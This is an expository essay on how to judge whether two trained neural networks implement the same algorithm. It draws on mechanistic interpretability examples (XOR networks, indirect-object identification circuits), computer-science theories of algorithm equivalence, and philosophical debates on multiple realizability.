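# Criteria for judging that two neural networks implement the same algorithm

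## The question and the concepts it needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted by training, rather than on instructions written by a programmer. Two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it by different steps. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover those steps from the numbers, therefore needs criteria for judging whether two trained networks run the same algorithm. Researchers have proposed several tests, which do not always agree. Much of the disagreement arises because the tests differ in how much detail they keep and how much error they allow.

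A system's input-output behaviour, or the function it computes, is the output it gives for each input, regardless of how it produces that output. An algorithm is the series of steps and intermediate quantities by which the system gets from inputs to outputs. Any description of an algorithm has a level, meaning how much detail it keeps, which can range from every weight to only the input-output behaviour. An implementation is a particular physical or numerical system that carries out the algorithm.

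### What a trained network is

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) explains neural networks starting from a single unit. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Perhaps the most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

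Training starts from random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. They describe a network as learning weights that implement an algorithm, with different parts of the network learning different steps. Two training runs on the same data from different random starting points (called "seeds") end with different weights, but it is harder to tell whether they end with different steps.

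### Two networks that compute one function

The exclusive or of *a* and *b*, where each is 0 or 1, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that no single threshold unit can compute this function. A network of such units therefore needs an intermediate step, and different networks can use different ones. The two networks below both compute exclusive or.

Network 1 is the worked example in the textbook by Jurafsky and Martin, who set the weights by hand. It has hidden units h1 = ReLU(a + b) and h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1), and its output is h1 − 2·h2. Network 2 has hidden units h1 = ReLU(a − b) and h2 = ReLU(b − a), and its output is h1 + h2.

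| a | b | Network 1: h1 | Network 1: h2 | Network 1: output | Network 2: h1 | Network 2: h2 | Network 2: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output columns match on every row, but the hidden columns don't. Network 1 counts the inputs that are 1. Its h1 is that count, its h2 is the amount by which the count exceeds one, and its output is the count, minus two if there is an excess. Network 2 compares the inputs. Its h1 is 1 only when *a* is on and *b* is off, its h2 is 1 only when *b* is on and *a* is off, and its output is the sum of h1 and h2.

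The networks also discard different information. In Network 1, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical hidden values, so the hidden layer records how many inputs were on but not which. In Network 2, those two cases produce different hidden values, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical ones.

O'Reilly's *Appendix A. Exercise Solutions*, from a course book on neural networks, writes exclusive or in two ways, as "*a* and not *b*, or *b* and not *a*" and as "*a* or *b*, and not both". Network 2 follows the first formula exactly. Network 1 only resembles the second, because its h1 reaches 2 when both inputs are on, whereas a logical "or" is true whether one or both are on. Whether Network 1 runs the "or, and not both" algorithm depends on whether we treat 1 and 2 as the same value, which is a choice about the level of description.

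### Marr's three levels

The usual terms for separating what a system computes from how it computes it come from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds, and Marr derives the choice of addition from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition, whatever is inside the machine. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm. The register might store prices as decimal numerals,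 add the rightmost digits first, and carry when a sum exceeds 9. That procedure would not work with Roman numerals, so the choice of algorithm depends on the representation. The bottom level is the hardware, which may be mechanical or electronic.

A child who adds two numbers on paper from right to left, carrying digits, may be using the same algorithm as the register on entirely different hardware. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realizability. Marr also noted the opposite case, in which several algorithms can perform the same task using the same notation. The two small networks are an example, since they agree at the top level and differ at the middle one, though the same computer could run both.

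Marr called the levels only loosely coupled, but outputs can still give some evidence about the middle level. He observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first algorithm for depth vision as an account of the brain mainly because of evidence from experiments on perception. The two small networks also differ when tested outside their usual inputs. When *a* and *b* are both 0.5, Network 1 gives 1 and Network 2 gives 0. So "the same function" always means the same function over a stated set of inputs.

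An earlier memo by Marr and Poggio, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels instead of three. The extra one covered the choice of particular mechanisms for an algorithm, before those mechanisms are realised in hardware. A trained network is harder to analyse this way than a cash register because no designer wrote down its middle level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts the training objective at the top and individual neurons and circuits at the bottom, and researchers have to infer the representations and processes in between. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that without some interpretation of the activations, the only algorithm one can point to is the whole run of multiplications and additions from input to output. Almost any two networks with different weights would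 then run different algorithms, and the question would be trivial.

### Circuits, ablations and interventions

To say anything less trivial, researchers have to find the parts of a network that matter and work out what they do. They start from the computational graph, in which each node is a component or quantity in the network's calculation and each edge is an influence of one on another. A circuit is a part of this graph that researchers consider responsible for a given behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that made the term "circuit" popular, uses features as nodes. Features are directions in the space of a layer's activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as a curve at a certain angle. Later work on language models often uses whole attention heads instead, which are components that move information from one word position to another.

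The standard example is indirect-object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied it in the language model GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model reads an unfinished sentence such as "John and Mary went out; John gave a drink to" and must complete it with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads and proposed that the heads carry out a three-step procedure: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. They then asked how faithful the circuit was, meaning how closely it reproduced the full model's behaviour.

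Checking such a claim requires interfering with the network. An ablation removes or neutralises a component to see what changes. The crudest version sets the component's activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, probably because later components rely on the earlier one's average value. They instead replaced the activation with its mean over a set of reference sentences, which removes only the information that varies across those sentences.

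Setting h2 to zero in Network 1 changes the outputs for the four rows of the table to 0, 1, 1, 2, so the network goes wrong only when both inputs are on. The same change in Network 2 gives 0, 0, 1, 0, so that network goes wrong only when *b* is on alone. A single ablation therefore distinguishes two networks whose original outputs are the same on all four rows.

An intervention on activations is any deliberate change to an internal value while the network runs. Ablation is one kind. A more informative kind is the interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value computed on one input with the value computed on another. For example, we can run each network on (0, 0) but give one hidden unit the value it would have had on a different input. In Network 1, giving h1 its value from either (0, 1) or (1, 0) makes the output 1. In Network 2, h1 has this effect only with its value from (1,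 0), and h2 only with its value from (0, 1). No hidden unit in Network 2 does what h1 does in Network 1, so relabeling the units would not make the networks match.

### What hangs on the answer

Interpreting a network is slow, and for large networks it can be impractical. If two networks run the same algorithm, an explanation of one carries over to the other. Sun and Toneva (2026) give this as their first motivation in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Researchers could show that a small model matches a large one on some task, then study only the small one. Sun and Toneva test the idea on indirect object identification (IOI). Earlier researchers had found that Pythia models across a wide range of sizes share a circuit for this task, and that it differs from GPT-2's. An explanation of a small Pythia model might then serve for a large one, but could mislead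 about GPT-2. Sun and Toneva speak of shared "interpretations" relative to a chosen level of description, because a definition of "same algorithm" that names no level leads to pathological results.

The hope that an explanation of one network will apply to many others rests on universality, the claim that separately trained networks arrive at the same features or algorithms. Olah and colleagues put it as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called the claim speculative, though they had found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. How far explanations can transfer depends on what "analogous" means. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, separates a weak form of universality, in which networks converge on algorithms or recurring patterns of computation but may encode them differently, from a strong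 form that would let fine-grained findings transfer more readily. If only the weak form holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not generalise to the next. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) raises the worse possibility that, if small networks trained on one task can learn unrelated circuits, a large language model may contain many unrelated circuits for a single task at once.

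Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two networks implement the same algorithm. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to read a string of binary digits and report whether the number of 1s so far was odd, a task that extends exclusive or to longer inputs. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then used interchange interventions to find the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer in each network. They counted a set as sufficient if swapping its activations steered the output correctly more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

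They ran the same kind of search on IOI in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same design that differed from one another only in seed. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, and each of the five needed two. With the threshold at 95%, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three. These counts show that the circuits differ, but the algorithms could still be the same, because three heads in one model may share a step that two perform in another, and because the counts change with the threshold.

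Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two circuits can't be judged the same by matching head numbers. He lists five respects in which components of different models might correspond: what they do, where in the network they sit, when in training they appear, how they connect to other components, and what region of weight space they occupy. He tested position and timing on heads that attend to the immediately preceding word or word fragment, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads emerged at about the thousandth training step in all the models, but their positions varied a good deal more. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which he regards as necessary but not sufficient for knowing what they do.

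### Four candidate criteria

Proposed criteria for "same algorithm" range from loose to strict, and Networks 1 and 2 meet some but not others. The loosest requires only the same outputs, which the two networks give on their four inputs. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) recounts that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this weak equivalence and reserved strong equivalence for systems that also share an algorithm and a functional architecture, the set of basic operations the algorithm uses. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) also ranks sameness of outputs as the weakest form of equivalence, since infinitely many algorithms compute any given function. At the strict end, the weights must be the same up to relabelling, meaning that the order in which the hidden units are listed doesn't matter, and the two networks fail. A third criterion requires the same graph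 of steps. The networks pass if the graph shows only the wiring, because each has two inputs feeding two hidden units that feed one output, but they fail if it also records what each unit computes. A fourth requires both networks to fit the same high-level causal model, a small graph of named variables, each computed from others, that represents a candidate algorithm. A network fits when interventions on it have effects that match those of the corresponding interventions on the model, a relation called causal abstraction. Both networks fit a model whose only variables are *a*, *b* and the output. If the model also includes a variable for the number of inputs that are on, that variable has a counterpart in the hidden layer of Network 1 but not in that of Network 2.

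## Arguments from computer science: is "the same algorithm" a well-defined relation?

The four criteria disagree about Networks 1 and 2, and computer science has no agreed rule for deciding whether two programs implement the same algorithm, even when people write the programs by hand. *The prospects for mathematical logic in the twenty-first century*, by Buss, Kechris and colleagues, records a June 2000 panel discussion in which the logician Richard Shore listed finding a formal definition of "algorithm" among three problems he called "probably pie-in-the-sky". He wanted a precise equivalence relation on programs that holds when two programs express the same algorithm, perhaps in different languages, and fails when they only compute the same function.

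An equivalence relation relates everything to itself, holds in both directions, and is transitive, which means that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Any equivalence relation on programs sorts them into groups that don't overlap, and each group could count as one algorithm.

In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argued that no well-defined relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". They considered only deterministic programs that do a bounded amount of work per step and don't interact with anything while running. This restriction strengthens their argument, because a relation that worked for all programs would also have to work for these.

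### A language that doesn't prejudge the question

Defining "the same algorithm" as a relation on programs requires choosing a set of programs. Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape, are the traditional choice, but translating programs into Turing machines can remove the differences we want to compare. Suppose we write two programs for the greatest common divisor, one using division and one using repeated subtraction, and then translate both for a Turing machine that stores the number *n* as *n* strokes. The natural way to divide strokes is to subtract repeatedly, so both programs translate to the same Turing machine program.

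Blass and colleagues therefore used abstract state machines, a model that Gurevich invented. *The Generic Model of Computation* (Dershowitz, 2012) explains how they work. A state is a collection of objects, with named functions and relations on them, that holds everything that determines what happens next. A program consists of assignments, conditional tests and instructions to do several things at once. It describes a single step, which the machine repeats until nothing is left to do. The programmer chooses the basic operations, so "take the remainder" can be one step or many.

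Gurevich proved that abstract state machines can reproduce, state by state, any procedure that meets three conditions: it moves between states by a fixed rule, the rule does not depend on how the objects are encoded, and the values of a fixed, finite set of expressions determine each step.

Two procedures are behaviourally equivalent if they share all their states, can start from the same ones, and always move from a given state to the same next state. Blass, Gurevich and colleagues explain in *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) that they deliberately made this relation as fine as possible, because a finer relation makes theorems like Gurevich's stronger. The relation is too fine to define "same algorithm", because renaming a variable changes the states and so breaks the equivalence. Dershowitz describes a looser version that permits renaming but still requires the two procedures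 to match step by step.

### Three versions of Euclid's algorithm

Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual modern version divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. A third version replaces the remainder with the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller, above or below. For 21 and 8, the three versions run as follows.

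| Version | Numbers computed along the way | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 5, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Subtraction | 13, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Nearest multiple | 3, 1, 0 | 1 |

The subtraction run produces every non-zero remainder in the first row, and also produces 13 before it reaches 5. In the nearest-multiple run, the multiple of 8 nearest to 21 is 24, which is 3 away, and the multiple of 3 nearest to 8 is 9, which is 1 away. The two runs share only their first pair of numbers, 21 and 8, and their last, 1 and 0.

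Behavioural equivalence separates all three versions, but mathematicians call each of them the Euclidean algorithm. Blass and colleagues think it is reasonable either to distinguish the versions or to treat them as the same. The subtraction version is slower, and a child who can't yet divide could carry it out. But people who call the division version "Euclidean" apparently regard it as Euclid's method, although Euclid subtracted.

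Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, uses a similar pair of programs to argue that the relation we need runs in one direction only. Any program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, since repeated subtraction is one way to get a remainder. A program that gets remainders by long division implements only the remainder version. Seiller concludes that implementation gives a preorder, a relation that is transitive but need not be symmetric. One program can then implement many algorithms, some more detailed than others.

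Blass and colleagues had noticed the same asymmetry in ordinary speech. Someone who comes to understand a detailed program B may exclaim that it is "just the same as" the abstract program A, but would hardly say the reverse. They thought that this person, if pressed, would concede that B only implements A. Seiller instead takes the one-way relation of implementation as basic. On this view, two networks can implement the same algorithm and still differ in everything the algorithm leaves open, as Networks 1 and 2 do when the description contains only *a*, *b* and the output.

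### Different purposes, different verdicts

One person may also judge the same two programs differently on different occasions. Suppose program P computes *f* and program Q computes *g*, each in linear time and logarithmic memory. One way to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)) is to run Q, store all of *g*(*x*), and give it to P. This takes linear time, but the stored result takes far more than logarithmic memory. The other way is to start P first and rerun Q from the beginning whenever P needs a character of *g*(*x*), keeping only that character. Memory use stays logarithmic, but the time becomes quadratic.

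Blass and colleagues say that these are different algorithms for someone working under strict limits on time or memory. If quadratic time is fast enough, the choice between them may be an implementation detail. A mathematician who uses an algorithm in a proof cares mainly about its underlying idea and hardly at all about time or memory. Blass and colleagues conclude that different purposes will lead to different notions of sameness.

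### The argument from gradual change

Blass and colleagues doubt that judgments of "the same algorithm" would be transitive, even if we gave up on a universal relation and considered only those of one person with one purpose.

Their main example is a tree of 63 yes-or-no questions on six levels, with 64 possible results at the bottom. The ordinary program starts with the top question, uses each answer to select one of two questions on the next level, and reaches a result after six questions. A very different program gets the answers to all 63 questions at once and looks up the result in a table with a row for each of the 2^63 possible sets of answers.

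A series of programs connects the ordinary program (*k* = 1) to the giant table (*k* = 63). Program *k* asks the first *k* questions, counting from the top of the tree, and uses a table of 2^*k* rows to look up the point in the tree that the replies lead to. It then asks any further questions one at a time. Each increase in *k* moves one more question into the table, which seems to change only an implementation detail. But if every neighbouring pair counts as the same algorithm and the two ends do not, then "the same algorithm" is not transitive, so it is not an equivalence relation.

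The example also shows that behavioural equivalence can be too coarse. If each program does all its work in a single step, the ordinary program and the giant table have identical states and transitions. To distinguish them, Blass and colleagues had to add variables recording which queries each program had made.

Familiar sorting methods form similar chains. Quicksort picks one element of a list as a "pivot", separates the other elements into smaller and larger ones, and sorts each part the same way. A common variant uses the median of three elements as the pivot, and using five would hardly make it a new algorithm. If the number keeps growing, the program eventually finds the median of the whole list before it sorts anything. Blass and colleagues overstate the difficulty of this step when they call it practically as hard as sorting, since a median can be found in time proportional to the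 list's length. Still, few programmers would recognise the result as traditional quicksort.

Blass's way of alphabetising exam papers is a clearer example. He deals them into small stacks, sorts each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and merges the stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all, and textbooks treat those as two algorithms.

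Any precise relation must either divide each of these chains at a point where almost nothing changes or put both ends in the same group. Either choice will conflict with somebody's ordinary judgment. A precise relation is still possible, since behavioural equivalence is precise and transitive.

### Definitions that stipulate what counts

Several researchers have proposed precise definitions anyway. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, defines an algorithm as a class of programs, much as Frege defined the number 42 as the class of all sets with 42 members. He lists rewrites that leave a program "essentially" the same:

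- swapping the order of two unrelated tasks;
- taking one pass out of a loop and performing it separately;
- splitting a loop that does two unrelated jobs into two loops;
- deleting a calculation whose result the program never uses.

Two programs express the same algorithm if some series of rewrites turns one into the other. Relabelling a network's hidden units would be one such rewrite.

Yanofsky considers only primitive recursive programs, in which the number of times a loop runs is fixed before it starts. He counts two programs as the same algorithm if a series of permitted rewrites, however long, turns one into the other. This makes the relation transitive, but it also means that two programs can be the same algorithm however different they look. He calls the choice of rewrites subjective and expects other people to choose differently for other purposes. The possible choices range from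 treating every program as a different algorithm to treating all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm.

In *Elementary recursive algorithms*, Moschovakis (2021) expresses algorithms as systems of recursive equations, rather than programs, over a stated set of basic operations. The equations for mergesort, for example, specify that a list is sorted by sorting each half and merging the results, and that a one-element list is left as it is. They don't specify which half to sort first or where to store the intermediate lists. Moschovakis leaves such choices to the implementation, so programs that differ in these ways can still implement the same algorithm. He admits that this lack of specificity is a weakness. Because of it, he needs a further definition of which programs implement the equations, since a program can compute the right function without implementing them. The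 equations also depend on the basic operations. A version of Euclid's algorithm that takes remainders as given needs different equations from one that has only subtraction and comparison.

Dowek (2023), in *Execution traces and reduction sequences*, builds on Gurevich's work and defines an algorithm as a set of traces, where a trace lists the states a procedure passes through, in order. His example finds the largest odd divisor of a number by halving it until the result is odd, so its trace for 12 is 12, 6, 3. A short program for this task, observed one instruction at a time, has the longer trace 12, 12, 12, 6, 6, 6, 3, 3, 3, 3, because testing whether a number is even doesn't change it. Dowek allows an observer to skip states, provided that the first and last are kept and that the number skipped in a row stays within a fixed limit. The same program therefore expresses two algorithms, one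 for each set of traces.

With any fixed limit on skipping, we can't get the remainder version of Euclid's algorithm by skipping states in the subtraction version. Starting from 1,000 and 1, the subtraction version needs 999 subtractions, while the remainder version needs one division. This gap can grow without bound as the inputs get larger, so it will exceed any limit we set.

Concurrency theory, the study of processes that run side by side and interact, uses a relation called bisimulation. Two systems are bisimilar if we can pair their states so that the starting states form a pair and, from any pair, each visible move by one system has a matching move by the other that leads to another pair.

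Bisimulation can distinguish two systems that have the same complete traces. For example, one drinks machine might take a coin and then let the customer choose tea or coffee, while another takes a coin and immediately settles, unpredictably, into offering only tea or only coffee. Both allow the sequences "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", but they aren't bisimilar, because only the first machine has a state after the coin where either drink is possible. For deterministic systems, bisimulation amounts to having the same visible traces.

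Whether two programs are bisimilar then depends on which moves are visible. If every intermediate number is visible, the remainder and nearest-multiple versions of Euclid's algorithm are not bisimilar. If only the inputs and the answer are visible, a variant called weak bisimulation, which ignores internal steps, counts all three versions as the same. This may explain why Yanofsky puts bisimilarity at the coarse extreme, alongside computing the same function, while Doubrovinski (2026), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, lists it among the criteria between computing the same function and having the same text.

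### What fixing a level and a purpose settles

Several of the objections weaken once we fix the basic operations, the visible states and the intended use. Whether the three versions of Euclid's algorithm are the same then depends on which description we choose. They differ if taking a remainder is one step and every step counts, but all three fit the looser description "make the larger number smaller without changing which numbers divide both, and repeat". The two ways of computing *f*(*g*(*x*)) are different algorithms when time or memory matters, and can be the same when neither does. The one-way relation is also no longer a problem, because at a fixed level we can ask whether both programs implement the same description.

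This still leaves open which level to choose. Since we would learn very little from a complete list of a network's matrices, Seiller asks whether a program has a succinct algorithm, meaning a description whose size becomes a vanishing fraction of the program's as programs grow. A counting argument shows that the proportion of programs with such a description tends to zero. Seiller infers that we shouldn't expect one for a network with generic parameters. But training doesn't pick parameters at random, so we can't conclude from this result whether trained networks have succinct algorithms.

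Fixing a level and a purpose doesn't answer the argument from gradual change, because Blass and colleagues fixed the judge and the goal before raising it.

### Distances instead of a yes or no

A distance between programs might work better, because it can reflect small differences without requiring a sharp boundary between algorithms. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* proposes a practical score that compares Python programs by their outputs, growth in memory use, basic operations and complexity. Two implementations of the same algorithm need not be at distance zero, but they should be closer together than implementations of different algorithms. On a test set of 350 programs for sorting a list, searching a list and recognising prime numbers, the scores helped to classify programs by algorithm and detect near-duplicates. However, developers and reviewers supplied the correct labels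 by naming each program's algorithm, so these results depend on the human judgments that Blass and colleagues question.

Doubrovinski's distance doesn't rely on labels. It comes from Hilbert's 24th problem, which David Hilbert considered for his 1900 list of problems but left out. Doubrovinski interprets this as the question of when two proofs are essentially identical. Because logicians can translate proofs into programs, the question also applies to algorithms.

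The definition uses transformations that turn any program, not just the two we are comparing, into one that computes the same function. A transformation's complexity is roughly the length of its shortest description. To get from program *i* to program *j*, we apply a chain of these transformations. The chain's complexity is that of its most complex transformation, and the distance *d*(*i*, *j*) is the lowest complexity of any chain from *i* to *j*.

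An apparent loophole is to copy program *j* into the comments of program *i*, one character at a time, and then flip a switch that makes the comments run and turns the old code into comments. Each step looks trivial, but a general rule for flipping the switch is safe only if the two halves compute the same function, and no procedure can check this for all programs. The transformation would need the relevant information about *i* and *j* built in, which makes it complicated.

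Doubrovinski proves that for any function, some programs that compute it are arbitrarily far apart. If all the distances stayed below some bound, a finite set of transformations would generate every program for the function from a single one. A computer could then list all of those programs, which is known to be impossible. He also shows that changing the programming language alters the distances by at most a constant. Replacing one subroutine with another moves the whole program by at most the distance between the two subroutines plus a constant.

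The distance has little practical use, though. For functions defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can estimate it even roughly, even if the procedure could tell which programs halt. The unspecified constants also make the distance uninformative about short programs such as the versions of Euclid's algorithm. Doubrovinski leaves open whether natural requirements uniquely determine this distance. He adds that the construction doesn't carry over directly to proofs, because a computer can list all the proofs of a theorem.

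Doubrovinski's distance counts only the largest step in a series of changes, which gives the rule *d*(*i*, *k*) ≤ max(*d*(*i*, *j*), *d*(*j*, *k*)). This is stronger than the rule for an ordinary distance, where steps can add up, so 62 small changes to the question tree could put the ordinary program far from the giant table. Under Doubrovinski's distance the two would be close together, because a single simple transformation that moves one more question into the table could make all 62 changes. Apart from the constants, the stronger rule also makes "no further apart than *r*" transitive for every threshold *r*. This gives a family of equivalence relations, from fine to coarse, and someone still has to choose the threshold.

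Blass and colleagues said that there is no natural way to measure the distance between programs, and that even if there were, the right way to group programs would depend on the decision the grouping is meant to inform. Similarly, when a graded score measures how closely a network matches an algorithm, the cut-off for "the same" depends on what the match is for.

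## Arguments from philosophy: one process, many mechanisms

Philosophers of mind have argued over a version of this question about brains since the 1960s. In the 1950s, some had proposed that each kind of sensation is identical to a kind of brain process, as water is identical to H2O. If pain is identical to one kind of brain process, any two creatures in pain must both have that process.

Polger's *Multiple Realizability* (2024) recounts Hilary Putnam's 1967 objection to identifying kinds of mental state with kinds of brain state. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs can apparently all be hungry or in pain, but their brains differ a great deal, and reptiles, for example, have no cortex. Putnam thought it unlikely that all these animals share a kind of brain state whenever they share a kind of mental state. If they don't, hunger is multiply realizable, and a theory of hunger can't simply be a theory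 of one kind of brain state. Computers made the idea more attractive, since the same "copy" command runs on many kinds of hardware and no single physical process occurs in all of them.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science other than physics. He used the example of Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. The law applies to monetary exchanges, which people make with strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signed cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description of them all would be a long list joined by "or", and it would have to include every form of money that people could invent. Fodor concluded that every event in economics can be physical even if no kind of event in economics matches a kind in physics. He expected the same mismatch between psychology and neurology, and added that one could build machines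 with equivalent psychologies out of practically anything.

By the same reasoning, each step of an algorithm in a trained network is a pattern of activations, but the patterns that carry out that step in different networks may have nothing in common except their role.

### Describing both sides at the same grain

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) claim that Putnam's argument gets much of its force from describing minds coarsely and brains finely. Human hunger and octopus hunger count as the same state only if we ignore which foods each animal wants and how it looks for them. If we ignore as much detail about the brains, they may match too, and if we describe the hunger and the brains in fine detail, both differ between the two animals.

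They point out that neuroscientists routinely match brain areas across species. Korbinian Brodmann, who published his map of the human cortex in 1909, drew on 55 species of mammal and gave corresponding areas the same numbers. Researchers still study the visual cortex of macaques largely to learn about human vision. Brain imaging studies also fit people's brains to a common template and average their activity, which would obscure the results if each brain did things differently.

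Brodmann compared only mammals, so this evidence is better for close relatives than for Putnam's octopus. Bechtel and Mundale also stress that researchers use function to decide where one brain area ends and another begins. Some of the agreement between areas and functions is therefore a product of the method. The philosophy blog post *What is "the grain problem"?* raises another difficulty. We can easily order psychological descriptions from coarse to fine, for example from vision to colour vision to vision with three colour receptors. It's much less clear what the corresponding series would be for biology, and without one we can't tell when a psychological description and a biological one have the same grain.

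Polger and Shapiro (2016), in *The Multiple Realization Book*, offer a more precise test. Two things are multiple realizations of a kind if they meet four conditions:

- one way of classifying things puts them in the same kind;
- another way of classifying things puts them in different kinds;
- the features that separate them in the second classification are among those that unite them in the first;
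- the difference between them is more than the ordinary variation within the shared kind.

Two waiter's corkscrews with different-coloured handles fail the third condition, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. If one handle is slightly longer, they fail the fourth. Endicott gives further examples in *The Counter-Revolution over Multiple Realization*, a review of the book. A steel watch and a titanium watch that work on the same principles are not multiple realizations of a watch. The same would be true of a brain of neurons and a brain of computer chips that worked on the same principles. The test is whether the two need different explanations of how they work.

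Polger and Shapiro apply the test to a well-known experiment in which researchers redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could still see, but this is not a clear case of one function with two mechanisms. The function was not quite the same, because the rewired ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones. The mechanism was not clearly different either, because their auditory cortex had developed columns of cells sensitive to the orientation of lines, much like normal visual cortex.

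For neural networks, the test gives sensible results in easy cases. Listing a network's hidden units in another order is like changing the colour of a handle, and slightly changing one weight is like changing the handle's length. Networks 1 and 2 from the first section seem to meet all four conditions as realizations of exclusive or, since one counts its inputs and the other compares them, and this difference is part of how each gets its answer. Harder cases depend on the fourth condition, which requires us to know how much variation is ordinary for the kind. Endicott has a different complaint, which is that Polger and Shapiro say identities between mental and neural kinds are closer to the rule than the exception but offer hardly any specific ones.

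### Two circuits that match until the description gets finer

Bechtel and Mundale say that it makes little sense to ask whether two things are the same without specifying in what respect. Two small circuits in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) show what this means for algorithms. The circuits perform a task from psychology, which is to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match within both pairs or within neither. In the circuits, each object is 0 or 1.

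The first circuit, called the staged circuit, computes whether the first pair matches (B1) and whether the second pair matches (B2), then outputs 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. The direct circuit also computes whether the first pair matches (D1), but a separate component, D2, computes the final answer from all four inputs. The output is a copy of D2.

| What the description includes | Staged circuit | Direct circuit | Verdict |
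|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and output | Correct on all 16 inputs | Correct on all 16 inputs | Same |
| Also, a value for whether the first pair matches | B1 | D1 | Same |
| Also, how that value affects the output | Changing B1 reverses the output | Changing D1 has no effect | Different |

Suppose we trained a thousand networks on this task, and half came out like the staged circuit and half like the direct one. We could truthfully report that all thousand had converged on one algorithm, or that they had split evenly between two. A universality claim is therefore indefinite unless it specifies a level of description. At the coarsest level it is true of any set of networks with perfect accuracy, and at the level of exact weights it is almost certainly false, so we can learn about training only from claims about levels in between.

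### Weak and strong equivalence

Pylyshyn thought that psychology needed one privileged level. His strong equivalence, unlike weak equivalence, therefore requires the same steps and the same basic operations (the functional architecture). In *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), he argued that the comparison must include the architecture because "every algorithm implicitly presumes some functional architecture".

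For example, some programs find an item by going straight to its address. A machine that stores symbols on a tape can't run such a program directly, because it has no operation for jumping to an address. It can imitate a machine that has this operation by moving along the tape, but then the program runs directly only on the imitated machine. Similarly, a search that keeps halving a list of names needs an operation that determines which of two names comes first.

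Psychologists can't watch the steps of thought, so Pylyshyn looked for indirect evidence of them, such as response time. His example in *What is Cognitive Science?* is a pocket calculator that takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but adds large and small numbers equally fast. It also finds the logarithm of 1 unusually quickly. Explaining this pattern requires describing the calculator's method, including whether it has some answers stored in advance, and not just its electronics.

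Errors are another kind of evidence. In the late 1970s, researchers accounted for many of the seemingly random mistakes children make when learning subtraction by assuming a large number of small, specific rules, some of them faulty. They did this without using response times. Psychologists have also asked people to think aloud while solving problems, which can reveal intermediate steps, although people leave some out and sometimes invent others afterwards.

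Pylyshyn's remaining test is whether the result of an operation changes in a way that makes sense given what a person believes or wants. If it does, the operation can't be basic, because explaining the change requires further reasoning inside the operation. Pylyshyn calls an operation that doesn't change in this way "cognitively impenetrable". In one familiar illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we've measured them. The process that produces this illusion is a better candidate for a basic operation than, say, deciding whether to trust a stranger.

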